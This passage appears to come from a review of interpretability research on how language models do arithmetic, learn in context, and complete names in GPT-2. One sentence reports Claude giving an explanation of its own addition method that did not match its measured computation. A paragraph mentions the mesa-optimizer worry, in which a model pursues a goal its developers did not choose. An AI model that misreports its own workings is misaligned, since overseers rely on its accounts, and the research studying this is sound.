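Twenty of the model's 448 heads accounted for about 84% of the effect of all its heads, and eleven MLP layers accounted for about 95% of the effect of all the MLP layers. The model could still complete 80% of the sums when the researchers kept about 1% of the neurons and replaced the other neurons' activations with averages. Describing the inputs to those remaining neurons as waves in a, b and a + b preserved about 75% of their performance.

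The researchers call this the clock algorithm, but they don't know how the MLP layers turn the helices for a and b into one for a + b. They suspect the layers use the clock's trigonometric formulas but could not isolate this computation, and they note that Nanda and colleagues could not isolate it in the small network either. Both the clock and the pizza start with circles, so this missing step is needed to tell which one GPT-J uses. The researchers add that GPT-J may combine the clock with other methods. The helix for a + b mattered less in Llama, perhaps because its MLP layers have a different design.

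### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, gave a different account of some of the same models. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3 on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division problems that the models answered correctly. They concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorized answers. The heuristics are many simple rules that each make some answers a little more likely.

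For example, Llama 3 8B has a neuron that responds to subtraction problems whose answers are between 150 and 180. For 226 − 68, it raises the scores of the numbers in this range, including the right answer, 158. Other neurons respond to other features, such as whether the first number is even or whether the answer leaves a certain remainder when divided by a given number. The neurons can pick out 158 only in combination.

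The researchers found a circuit in Llama 3 8B with an average faithfulness of 0.96. This figure compares the score of the right answer with the highest score of any answer, so it isn't the share of problems the circuit answered correctly. In each of the last 16 layers, about 200 neurons, or 1.5%, were enough for high faithfulness. The researchers counted a neuron as following a rule if the problems that activated it most strongly overlapped by more than 60% with the problems that fit the rule. By this standard, 91% of the 3,200 neurons for each operation followed at least one rule.

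Removing all the neurons for one rule reduced accuracy on problems that fit the rule by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. Accuracy on other problems usually fell less. The remaining accuracy presumably came from other rules that also supported the right answer. The problems the model got wrong had a larger number of relevant neurons on average, but those neurons gave slightly less support to the right answer. Nikankin and colleagues had expected that the model might instead fail on problems covered by too few rules.

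In Pythia, the researchers found the same kind of mechanism throughout training, starting from the first checkpoint at which the model could do arithmetic well. The small networks, by contrast, memorized answers before they learned a general method. The researchers chose the rules themselves and acknowledge that the model's own categories may differ.

In a follow-up, *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) tested whether the same neurons work when a problem has a different format. They gave three Llama 3 models the same calculations in symbols, in Python code and as word problems, then ranked neurons by importance for each format and kept those near the top in all three. For addition and subtraction in the 8B model, keeping only these shared neurons in the later MLP layers preserved nearly all of the circuit's faithfulness, once they drew the shared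 set from each format's top 100 to 500 neurons per layer. They left the attention heads and earlier layers intact.

Naganna and colleagues also took calculations that the 8B model got right in one format and wrong in another, and copied the activations of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction and 80–85% in multiplication. Copying the same number of random neurons corrected almost none. They conclude that the formats use the same circuit and that errors come from differences in its activations. The experiment shows that the neurons carry the answer in a form the model can use in either format. But the copied activations came from a run in which the model had already found the answer, so they are weaker evidence of how it did so.

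For addition, 53.9% of the shared neurons fit the same set of rule types in all three formats, and the average over the four operations was 30.6%. A neuron's sets for different formats usually overlapped, though, and by much more than chance.

### Two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024. They used attribution graphs, diagrams of which features influence which others, drawn from a simplified copy of the model. Another Anthropic paper, *Circuit Tracing*, introduced the method. They found two paths working in parallel:

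- An approximate path combines a number near 36 with a number near 60 and finds that the sum is near 92.
- An exact path combines a number ending in 6 with a number ending in 9 and finds that the sum ends in 5.

The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the right answer. Lindsey and colleagues compare the features for combining digits to a memorized addition table.

These features also respond in text that contains no written sum. The feature for 6 + 9 responded to a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model has to predict the year of publication. The year before the first volume was 1959, so the answer is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 + 9, the model predicted 1998. This changed the output of Claude itself, not just that of the copy, so it is good evidence that the model uses the exact path.

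"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports that when Claude was asked how it had added 36 and 59, it described the method taught in schools, which is to add the ones, carry the 1 and add the tens. The researchers found no sign of this method in their graph of the model's computation. But the graph is incomplete, and they say their tools give satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they have tried.

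### How much the accounts conflict

Some of the disagreement comes from describing the same thing in different ways. Suppose a neuron's input is a wave in a + b with a period of 10, and the neuron is active only near the peak. Kantamneni and Tegmark would describe the wave, Nikankin and colleagues would describe a rule about the remainder when a + b is divided by 10, and Lindsey and colleagues might describe a feature for sums ending in 5. Finding a separate feature for each last digit doesn't rule out an underlying circle, since a sparse description can split a circle into arcs. Similarly, a wave with a long period could appear as a rule about a range of numbers or as a feature for sums near 92.

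The accounts also focus on different stages. Naganna and colleagues gave the shared neurons rule labels for addition in symbols, and about four in five of these labels concern the result rather than the numbers being added. We would expect this if many of these neurons read out a sum that earlier layers had already worked out, as the later MLP layers in GPT-J seem to do. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use waves, but consider them only part of a more complex mechanism. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* takes a similar view of language models in general, arguing that general mechanisms and simple heuristics exist side by side.

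Still, some of the disagreements are real. If GPT-J builds one representation of the sum that later layers use, its method is closer to an algorithm than to a collection of separate rules. The evidence for such a representation is strongest in GPT-J and weaker in Llama 3.1 8B, and Nikankin and colleagues worked mainly with the closely related Llama 3 8B. The models may therefore differ in how much they rely on a single representation of the sum.

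Findings also differ on whether attention or the MLP layers do the adding. Zhou and colleagues concluded that attention does most of the modular addition in GPT-2-XL, while in GPT-J the MLP layers seem to do it. This difference may come from the methods as well as the models. Zhou and colleagues measured what each part of the network wrote toward the answer, but a part can write a sum it didn't compute. Some of GPT-J's late attention heads pass on a sum that earlier MLP layers computed, and attention heads in GPT-2-XL could be doing the same.

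A rotation and a memorized table give the same last digit for all 100 pairs of digits, so we can't tell from the answers alone which one a model uses. Moving the activations to points between two digits, as Gupta and colleagues did with weekdays, might distinguish them. A rotation should then give an answer in between, while a table might jump from one digit to the next.

### What the clock gets wrong about language models

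The clock algorithm was useful because it gave researchers a reason to look for circles, and they found circles that affect the answers of several language models. But language models add differently from the small network in several ways.

The small network adds numbers on a circle of 113, where 112 is next to 0. A number's size therefore has no fixed meaning, and the network has no equivalent of an approximate answer. Language models have to get the size of a sum right, and GPT-2-XL got most sums wrong without the low-frequency components in its MLP layers.

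The frequencies are different too. The small network uses frequencies such as 14 and 35, which have no obvious connection with how people write numbers. The main periods in language models are 2, 5, 10 and 100, which fit the decimal system. By the Chinese remainder theorem, a number's remainders after division by 2 and 5 determine its last digit.

The language models are also less reliable than the small network, which was almost perfect on sums it had never seen. GPT-J, Pythia and Llama all made errors and did worse on larger numbers. The clock formula doesn't predict this, since it treats large and small numbers alike. The effect of an ablation is also harder to predict in the language models. Removing five frequencies left the small network no better than chance, but removing all the neurons for one rule from Llama 3 8B left most of its accuracy intact.

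These findings come from models released by 2024, and mostly from sums in which each number is a single token. Llama 3 uses a single token for each number up to 999, while Gemma 2 splits every number into digits. Kantamneni and Tegmark point out that a model like Gemma 2 needs a further method to combine the digits, and neither the clock nor the bag of heuristics describes such a method.

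## Do the simple accounts of learning from the prompt hold in trained models?

Language models can pick up a new pattern from the prompt while their weights stay fixed. After "sea → mer, bread → pain, dog →", a model may continue with "chien" without being told to translate. Researchers call this in-context learning, and two toy reconstructions have shaped how they explain it. One is a diagram of two attention heads that continue a repeated sequence. The other is an attention layer with weights set by hand so that it performs a step of gradient descent on the examples in the prompt.

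### How an induction head continues a pattern

An induction head makes token B more likely after token A if B followed A earlier in the text. Researchers at Anthropic found such heads in 2021 in two-layer transformers without MLP layers. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) then argued that these heads might produce most in-context learning in transformers of every size.

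The standard account relies on three vectors that every attention head computes. The position where the head is working has a query, and each position it can attend to has a key and a value. The better a position's key matches the query, the more attention that position gets. The value is what the head copies from that position.

Suppose a text mentions a Mr. Quimby, and the model splits the name into "Qu", "im" and "by". Later the text reads "Mrs. Quim", so A is "im" and B is "by".

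1. In the first layer, a previous-token head working at "by" copies "im" from the position before it. The residual stream at "by" now also contains the fact that the previous token was "im".
2. In the second layer, the induction head works at the second "im". Its query comes from this token and matches positions whose previous token was "im".
3. The key at "by" comes from what the previous-token head wrote there. It matches the query, so "by" gets most of the attention.
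4. The value at "by" comes from the token "by" itself. The head copies it, and the model predicts "by".

This takes two layers because the vector at "by" contains no information about the previous token until another head adds it. Olsson and colleagues checked this by changing the architecture so that each key mixed the current position's key with the previous one's. With this change, one-layer transformers, which otherwise show little in-context learning, developed it.

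The same behavior can also come from a different mechanism. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence that in GPT-2 an earlier head finds the first "im" and copies its position, rather than its identity, to the second "im". The induction head then shifts this position forward by one and attends there. The induction head's attention pattern alone doesn't distinguish the two mechanisms.

### Testing the picture with causal scrubbing

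In 2022 Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, tested the standard picture with its own method, causal scrubbing. Any explanation of a network implies that some of its internal values don't matter, or matter only because of one property. Causal scrubbing replaces those values with values from other inputs and measures how much worse the network does. For example, if a head supposedly records only whether a string has as many opening as closing brackets, researchers can replace its output with its output on any other string with the same answer. If the explanation is right, the loss should not rise.

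To make such replacements, the researchers rewrite the network so that each path through it has its own copy of the input. They can then feed the real text into the paths that are important according to the explanation and an unrelated text into the others. This is a form of resampling ablation.

Redwood's model had two layers with eight heads each and no MLP layers. Two heads in the second layer looked like induction heads. Redwood measured the model's loss on web text, at tokens after which repetition is usually a good guide to what comes next. Giving these two heads an unrelated text as input raised the loss by 0.053, from 0.160 to 0.213.

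The researchers then gave each path only the information that the standard picture allows. Values could depend only on the token at the attended position, and queries only on the current token. Keys could depend only on the previous-token head, which had to attend to the previous token every time. When each path was restricted separately, the model recovered 90% of the loss for values, 79% for keys and 51% for queries. With all three restrictions together, it recovered 35%, for a loss of 0.194. That is closer to the loss with scrambled induction heads (0.213) than to the intact model's loss (0.160).

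They tried four refinements:

| Account of the induction heads | Queries | Keys | Values | All three | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard picture | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% | 0.194 |
| 1. Include the average effect of every first-layer head | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% | 0.180 |
| 2. Also let queries and keys use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% | 0.173 |
| 3. Also run four first-layer heads without restrictions | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% | 0.165 |
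| 4. Replace the third change with a simple rule for three of those heads | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% | 0.167 |

The first refinement helps because many first-layer heads attend partly to the current token. This changes the token's vector predictably before the second layer reads it, and the induction heads have presumably learned to read the changed vector. The second refinement allows for matches on more than one token. In the example, both "Qu" and "im" match, which is better evidence of a repetition than "im" alone.

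The third deals with heads that attend to every earlier copy of the current token. At the word "Democratic", for example, one such head attends to every earlier "Democratic". An average attention pattern describes these heads badly, because the copies are in different places in each text. Running them and the previous-token head without restrictions recovered 91%, but made the account vaguer, since it no longer included what the heads contribute.

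The fourth refinement relies on the fact that all copies of a token enter the first layer with the same vector, so a head that attends to several copies of the current token produces the same output as one that attends only to the current token. Treating three heads this way recovered 86%. Most of the remaining gap came from the previous-token head, which doesn't always attend to the previous token. In "I've", for instance, the apostrophe takes up two tokens, and the head attends from "ve" back to "I". A rule that handled a few such cases separately raised the total to 89%.

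The standard picture therefore had the right heads and the main route between them, but it left out much of what those heads receive from the first layer. When Redwood's researchers described the experiment to some of the people who wrote the 2022 paper on induction heads, they guessed the result roughly correctly, so they had not thought of the diagram as complete. The 35% may also slightly understate how well the diagram explains induction, because the two heads probably do other things too, and the test counts those against it.

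In every row of the table, the joint score is close to the product of the three separate scores. For the standard picture, 0.51 × 0.79 × 0.90 is 0.36. If larger circuits followed the same rule, a diagram with ten parts that each recovered 90% would recover only about 35% as a whole.

Redwood ran a similar test on a three-layer transformer that judges whether a string of parentheses is balanced. The researchers proposed that two heads check whether there are as many opening as closing parentheses, and a third checks that no parenthesis closes before it opens. This account recovered 88% of the loss. Adding that the first two heads also check whether the string starts with an opening parenthesis raised the score to 93%. The researchers noted that they could not have known from the 88% alone that anything was missing. More detailed claims about how the network represents this information recovered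 only 72%.

These percentages can make an account look better than its loss does. The network was extremely confident, so shuffling the correct answers raised its loss from 0.0003 to 4.30. The account that recovered 72% had a loss of 1.22. About 26% of the strings were balanced, so always predicting a 26% chance of balance would have given a loss of only 0.57. In reply to this criticism, Redwood's researchers argued that the account still captures something real, and that correcting for its overconfidence would probably bring its loss well below that of a constant guess.

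### From small models to large ones

Redwood's test covered one very small model. Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers, the largest with 13 billion parameters. They identified induction heads by their behavior on a sequence of random tokens that was then repeated. An induction head had to attend to the token that came next the first time and make that token more likely. They measured in-context learning as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a text. Early in training, this difference rose abruptly from less than 0.15 to about 0.4, and induction heads formed during the same period. With a difference of 0.4, a model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th.

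The causal evidence comes from ablating the heads in models with up to six layers. In models without MLP layers, almost all in-context learning by this measure depended on induction heads. In models with MLP layers, induction heads clearly contributed, but the researchers considered the ablations only suggestive evidence that induction heads were the main mechanism.

Olsson and colleagues ran no ablations on the full-scale models, where their evidence was mostly that induction heads and in-context learning appear together. They also found some heads that do more than copy. One head in the 40-layer model passed the random-token test. When a text repeated the same sentences in English, French and German, this head also attended to the word whose translation should come next. They called their overall case circumstantial and warned that other kinds of head might form at the same time and matter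 more in large models.

Oddly, after the abrupt rise, the difference in loss was about 0.4 in every model, from one with two layers to one with 13 billion parameters. Large models are much better than tiny ones at learning a task from a few examples, so this measure probably misses much of that ability.

### Heads that copy words

The standard picture also does not easily explain translation, because a word and its translation often have different numbers of tokens. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* that language models have a second kind of induction head, which copies the meaning of a whole word. They call these concept induction heads, and the ordinary kind token induction heads.

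To find them, the researchers wrote prompts in which a random sequence of tokens led up to a word such as "waxwing", which the model splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". The prompt then repeated the sequence as far as "w". They took one head's output from the position just before this "w" and copied it into a run on a prompt with an unrelated first half. If "ax" became more likely, the head had affected a token two steps ahead, so it was probably carrying the whole word. With random tokens in place of a word, the largest such effects were at most a third as large.

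The two kinds of head attend to different tokens. Llama 2 7B splits "windowpane" into "window", "p" and "ane". When it is about to copy the word, its token heads attend to "window" and its concept heads attend to "ane", where the model has combined the pieces into one meaning. The standard diagram doesn't include a head that skips the next token and attends to the end of the word.

Ablation also separated the functions of concept heads and token heads. Feucht and colleagues gave models a list of ten words followed by a partial list of their translations, synonyms or antonyms. Ablating concept heads reduced accuracy on these tasks but did not affect exact copying. Ablating token heads stopped the model from copying nonsense but left translation largely intact. The model could still copy English words after either ablation, because either kind of head is enough. With 32 token heads ablated,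 Llama 2 7B paraphrased a sentence it should have repeated, changing "in many cases" to "many times", and Llama 3 8B rewrote a Python loop as an equivalent one-line expression.

The division isn't absolute, because some heads attend both to the next token and to the end of the word. The results for token heads were also less clear in Pythia-6.9B than in the other three models. Pythia was trained on 0.3 trillion tokens and the others on at least 2 trillion, though the models also differ in other ways.

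### Heads that carry a task

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, asked whether induction heads explain how models learn tasks from a few examples. They compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose outputs represent the task, such as naming a country's capital. To find function-vector heads, they shuffled the answers in a prompt so that its examples no longer showed the task, then replaced one head's output with its average over normal prompts for that task. If this made the correct answer more likely, the head carried information about the task.

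In 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, induction heads and function-vector heads were mostly distinct. The top 2% of heads by each measure had no overlap in seven models and an overlap of 5–15% in the others. But the two scores were related: function-vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile by induction score. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) had found a similar mixture in GPT-J. The heads with the largest effects attended to the answers in the examples, as induction heads might, but several did not behave like induction heads on repeated random tokens.

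This overlap had made the results of earlier ablation studies misleading. When Yin and Steinhardt ablated the strongest induction heads, the models did worse on few-shot tasks, which they had to learn from a few examples in the prompt. But in models with more than 1 billion parameters, ablating induction heads did about as little damage as ablating random heads when they spared the heads that also ranked in the top 2% for function vectors. Ablating function-vector heads still did serious damage when they spared the strongest induction heads.

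The comparison somewhat favors function-vector heads because the researchers selected them for their effect on few-shot prompts. To limit this advantage, they tested the ablations on tasks they had not used to select the heads. The two kinds of head mattered about equally in the smallest model, and the gap between them widened as models grew.

Yin and Steinhardt also repeated their ablations with Olsson and colleagues' measure. By that measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, although the difference shrank with size. The 2022 and 2025 papers therefore conflict less than they seem to. Induction heads help models predict tokens late in a text, while learning a task from ten examples depends mainly on other heads. Feucht and colleagues suggest that token induction heads matter little for such tasks because they rarely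 require exact copying.

Induction heads may still play a part during training. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, and function-vector heads appeared at around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had started as induction heads, but the researchers saw no function-vector head become an induction head. They speculate that induction is a simpler mechanism that helps a model learn the more complex function-vector mechanism. Preventing induction heads from forming would test this more directly.

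Function vectors explain less than the induction diagram was meant to. They show which heads carry the task and that those heads' output is enough to evoke it, but not how the heads work out the task from the examples. Induction heads also have roles in larger circuits, such as the one GPT-2 uses to complete names.

### A step of gradient descent in one attention layer

The gradient-descent account does describe how a model could work out a rule from examples. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) studies prompts made of pairs (x, y), followed by an x whose y is missing. Each prompt has its own hidden w, and its pairs follow the rule y = wx. In general, x is a list of numbers and w is a matrix, but single numbers are enough to show the idea.

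The usual way to find w by gradient descent is to start from w = 0 and reduce this loss over the N examples:

loss = (1/2N) Σ (wxᵢ − yᵢ)²

One step of size η gives

w = (η/N) Σ yᵢxᵢ

prediction = wx = (η/N) Σ yᵢ(xᵢx)

Now take an attention layer that uses its matching scores directly, without first turning them into shares that add up to 1. This is called linear attention, and its output is

output = Σ valueᵢ × (keyᵢ · query)

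If the weights make xᵢ the key, yᵢ the value and x the query, and multiply the result by η/N, the layer outputs exactly the prediction that gradient descent would make.

Suppose the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4), the last x is 3, and η is 0.3. One step of gradient descent gives w = 0.15 × (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = 1.5, so the prediction is 4.5. In the attention layer, the matching scores are 1 × 3 = 3 and 2 × 3 = 6, so the output is 0.15 × (3 × 2 + 6 × 4), which is also 4.5. The right answer is 6, so one step isn't enough. The layer also subtracts 1.5x from the y of each example, which leaves 0.5 and 1. A second layer can fit these remainders the same way, which brings w to 1.875 and the prediction to 5.625. Each layer updates the data while the network's own weights stay fixed.

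Von Oswald and colleagues then trained a single linear attention layer on many such prompts, each with ten examples. Its weights matched the construction except in scale. A layer with weights halfway between the trained and the hand-set ones did equally well. When the inputs were larger than any in training, the trained layer and gradient descent got worse in the same way. This match between hand-set and trained weights is unusually close. For parity, by contrast, a correct solution exists but training doesn't find it.

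The match became looser as the networks became more realistic. Transformers with several layers outperformed the same number of steps of plain gradient descent. A version of gradient descent that also transforms the inputs at each step described these transformers well, but with five layers the researchers could no longer average the trained and hand-set weights without increasing the loss. Networks with ordinary attention and layer normalization also resembled the construction less closely.

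The construction also assumes that each x and its y share one token. When x and y were separate tokens, a two-layer transformer seemed to use its first layer to combine them and its second to perform one step of gradient descent. The first layer works much like a previous-token head, so the researchers suggested that induction heads could be a special case of their mechanism.

The two accounts have different implications for a long-standing worry in AI safety, that training might produce a model that runs its own optimization process toward a goal its developers didn't choose. Safety researchers call such a model a mesa-optimizer. Olsson and colleagues saw no evidence of mesa-optimizers in their models, whereas von Oswald and colleagues described their trained transformers as examples. The optimization von Oswald's team found was very narrow and only reduced the squared error on the pairs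 in the prompt. The team expected the finding to explain only a limited part of in-context learning, but hypothesized that language models use similar mechanisms.

### Why pretrained models may be different

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, pointed out that it is easy to confuse the claim that some set of weights makes a transformer perform gradient descent on its prompt with the claim that training on ordinary text produces such weights. The construction proves the first claim. The experiments by von Oswald and colleagues show that training can find such weights when every prompt is a list of examples from the same family of problems, but language models train on text that rarely looks like this.

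Shen and colleagues also compared the hand-set weights with those of LLaMA-7B, a 2023 language model. At LLaMA's size, the construction's key and query matrices would be more than 99.99% zeros, but LLaMA's are much less sparse. This difference is weaker evidence against the construction than it seems, because rotating the residual stream would replace the zeros with other numbers without changing what the layer computes. Their better objection is that the construction divides by the number of examples, and they saw no explanation of how a model would get that number.

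Their experiments on order are more convincing. Gradient descent on a whole batch of examples gives the same result whatever order they come in. When the researchers gave LLaMA-7B eight examples in ten different orders, its output probabilities varied considerably, and more than when they trained the model on the examples with methods that depend on order, such as training on one example at a time.

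They also compared the model's predictions after reading examples with its predictions after training on the same ones. The ten most likely tokens overlapped less between these two cases than between two prompts that listed the examples in different orders. Training on eight examples gave only 42% accuracy at sorting news by topic, and it took 512 examples to reach 69%. In most of their tests, putting a few examples in the prompt worked better than training on them.

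But this comparison doesn't rule out the original construction. Shen and colleagues trained for 200 passes through the examples, while the construction takes one step per layer. They changed either the whole model or part of a single layer, whereas the construction updates a small implicit model that could be anywhere in the network. They acknowledge that they could not search every possible part and conclude that the equivalence is still an open hypothesis.

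Dai and colleagues (2023) made the stronger claim that when a language model reads examples, its activations change as if someone had trained the model itself on them. In *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison with an untrained model, which can't learn from a prompt. Averaged over five tasks, the similarity between the changes in attention outputs from reading examples and those from gradient descent was about 0.09 for both the trained and untrained models. They also showed that normalizing the vectors before comparing them, as Dai and colleagues had done, could give a similarity of 0.25 to purely random changes.

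Deutch and colleagues also identified a structural difference. When a model reads a prompt, each layer can use only what earlier layers have computed, while in ordinary gradient descent the update to a layer also depends on the layers after it. They designed a version of gradient descent without this dependence, which raised the average similarity over six tasks from 0.10 to 0.17, still a low figure. Their results count against the claim by Dai and colleagues, but much less against the construction by von Oswald and colleagues, which doesn't need information from later layers.

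### When two computations give the same output

Later work made the connection between prompts and weight updates more general, but also less informative about mechanism. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, proved that the effect of a prompt on a transformer block is the same as that of a particular change to the weights of its MLP layer. Suppose the attention layer outputs a vector a without the prompt and a + d with it. The MLP layer first multiplies this vector by a weight matrix W. The result W(a + d) is equal to (W + ΔW)a if

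ΔW = (Wd)aᵀ / |a|²

because aᵀa divided by |a|² is 1. So removing the prompt and adding ΔW to the weights leaves the output the same.

This holds for any prompt and any weights, even random ones, so it can't show that a model has learned to learn. The required change also depends on the token being processed, whereas ordinary training produces one set of weights for all inputs. As tokens arrive, the changes form a sequence that looks like gradient descent, but Dherin and colleagues point out that any sequence of additions to a matrix has this form for a suitably chosen loss. They also say that the model never computes the weight update. For linear attention with specially chosen weights, they do recover an actual gradient descent step on the prompt's examples, in line with von Oswald and colleagues.

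Kaneko and Baldwin (2026), in *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, found another such correspondence for prompts that contain a model's earlier answers and their scores. They proved that attention with particular weights can combine these answers in much the same way as a policy gradient, a training method that makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The correspondence is exact only under simplifying conditions.

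To show that a pretrained model runs gradient descent internally, researchers would need to find the algorithm's intermediate steps inside the model. In the construction by von Oswald and colleagues, each layer leaves every example with a remainder, which is the part of y that the current w fails to predict. If a language model worked this way, its activations should contain such remainders, and altering one should shift the final answer by a predictable amount.

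## What does the diagram of the name-completion circuit in GPT-2 leave out?

The induction-head diagram describes two steps in a very small model. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) drew a much larger diagram of how GPT-2 small completes a prompt like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". The task is called indirect object identification, because Mary is the indirect object of "gave". GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, and it learned from ordinary web text.

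A language model gives every token a score, then converts the scores into probabilities. Wang and colleagues measured the margin, which is the right name's score minus the wrong one's, so their circuit explains why GPT-2 prefers "Mary" to "John" but not why it expects a name. Over 100,000 prompts the margin averaged 3.56, enough to make "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John", and the right name scored higher than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The average probability of the right name was only 49%, because other words are possible too.

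### Three steps and 26 heads

A simple rule is enough for the task: find the names, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues found heads in GPT-2 that correspond to these steps.

1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend back to the first "John". They record in the residual stream that the name is a repeat, and where it appeared before.
2. At the last word, "to", S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) attend to the second "John" and pick up this record. What they write changes the queries of later heads, which then attend less to "John".
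3. Also at "to", name-mover heads attend mainly to "Mary" and copy it, which raises its score.

The researchers found these heads by working backward from the output with a technique they call path patching. They ran the model on a normal prompt but changed what one head sent to one destination, using its output on a sentence with three unrelated names. If the margin fell sharply, that connection mattered. This led them first to the name movers, then to the heads that affect the name movers' queries, and so on. The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes:

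| Class | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Name mover | 3 | Copy the remaining name to the output |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Reduce the name movers' attention to the repeated name |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | Detect the repetition |
| Previous-token | 2 | Supply the induction heads |
| Induction | 4 | Detect the repetition by another route |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Take over when researchers ablate the name movers |
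| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the score of the names they attend to |

The three-step story covers only the first three classes, or ten of the 26 heads.

### Duplicate routes, pointers and negative heads

The induction heads do the same job as the duplicate-token heads. A previous-token head copies "John" to the next word, "went", and an induction head at the second "John" then attends to "went". In the standard account, the induction head should make "went" more likely. Here its output instead gives later heads the position of the first "John". Wang and colleagues did not work out how.

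The rule "discard the repeated name" is also slightly misleading about what the S-inhibition heads pass on. They carry two signals, one for which name to avoid and one for which position to avoid. To separate them, the researchers replaced these heads' output with their output on altered sentences, and measured the margin:

| Signal for the name | Position signal unchanged | Position signal swapped |
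|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| From an unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Swapped | 1.77 | −3.16 |

A negative margin means the model scores "John" above "Mary". Swapping only the position signal makes the margin negative, while swapping only the name signal leaves "Mary" ahead. The position signal contributes a little over twice as much as the name signal. GPT-2 therefore mostly avoids a place in the sentence, though someone who had read only the three-step rule would probably have guessed that it avoids a particular name.

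The two negative heads are harder to explain as part of solving the task, since they lower the score of the right answer. Wang and colleagues speculated that they help the model hedge, which would limit the penalty when it is wrong. *Copy Suppression* (2023) explains them by a more general function, which is to lower the score of a token that earlier components already predict. They respond less when that prediction is weaker, so they partly cancel the effects of changes to earlier heads. The second negative head also has less to respond to when the first has already suppressed a name, so it suppresses the name more if researchers ablate the first.

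Wang and colleagues found the backup heads by accident, when they ablated all three name movers at once to check that they hadn't missed any. They expected the model to fail, but the margin fell by only 5%. Other heads had started to copy the name, and one of the negative heads had started to raise the right name's score. The team kept the eight backup heads with the largest effects, a cutoff they call arbitrary. Only four of the eight behave much like name movers in the intact model. Of the other four, two attend equally to both names and copy both, one favors the first "John", and one attends to the second "John" and lowers its score.

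### How the circuit did in its discoverers' tests

Wang and colleagues tested their circuit in more ways than most later researchers have tested theirs. To test faithfulness, they replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with that head's average output over sentences with three unrelated names. The margin fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit kept 87% of it.

They also compared it with a simpler circuit of 13 heads, which left out the backup heads, the negative heads, and a few induction and duplicate-token heads with less distinct attention patterns. The simpler circuit's margin came within 0.1 of the full model's, so by faithfulness alone, the less complete diagram is the better one. This is probably partly because leaving out the negative heads raises the margin, which offsets other losses.

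The researchers therefore also tested completeness by removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model. If the circuit contains everything the model uses, the two margins should stay close. They did when the researchers removed random sets of heads or whole classes, which was not true of the 13-head circuit. But when the researchers searched for the worst set by adding one head at a time, the gap grew to as much as 3.09, almost the whole original margin. The 13-head circuit did about as badly in this search. The worst sets mixed heads from several classes, and nobody could explain them.

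In all these tests the MLP layers ran normally. Ablating any one of them except the first made little difference, but ablating all the later ones together left GPT-2 unable to do the task. The diagram shows how information moves between words but leaves out what the MLP layers do to it.

One of the circuit's discoverers later tested it with causal scrubbing, the method Redwood had used on induction heads. The circuit kept 50% of the margin when the MLP layers were still free to run, and 22% under a stricter version that allowed only direct connections between the circuit's heads. In both cases, results varied so much between prompts that the standard deviation was larger than the average. The researcher thought the score was lower than the original test's 87% probably because resampling does more damage than averaging in this task, and because causal scrubbing tests individual paths, while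 the original test let a head receive information from anywhere in the circuit. The researcher became less confident in the explanation but did not think the scores refuted it. The circuit was probably one of the best small sets of paths, with many other paths that also mattered but had no short description.

### Why ablation can make an important head look unimportant

The backup heads are an example of self-repair. When researchers ablate a component, later components change their output, which partly compensates for the ablation.

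Suppose component A adds 1 to the score of the right answer, and component B adds 1 only if A hasn't. Ablating A alone changes nothing because B takes over, and ablating B alone changes nothing because it was inactive. Testing one component at a time would therefore suggest that neither matters, but ablating both lowers the score by 1. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that a perfectly inactive backup like B can be indistinguishable from a useless component by its activation, its gradient and the effect of ablating it alone.

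In their measurements on GPT-2 small, ablating the three name movers lowered the margin by 0.28, from 2.57. Ablating the backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' individual effects. To find backups, they ablated each candidate head with the name movers in place and again without them, then ranked the heads by how much their effect grew. They scored the ranking from 0 to 1, where 0.5 is chance and 1 means that every known backup ranks above every other head. Their method scored 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best standard method that uses only the intact model. When they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the score fell to about 0.40, so the backups respond to the loss of the name movers in particular. The main limitation is that researchers must already know the primary heads to find their backups.

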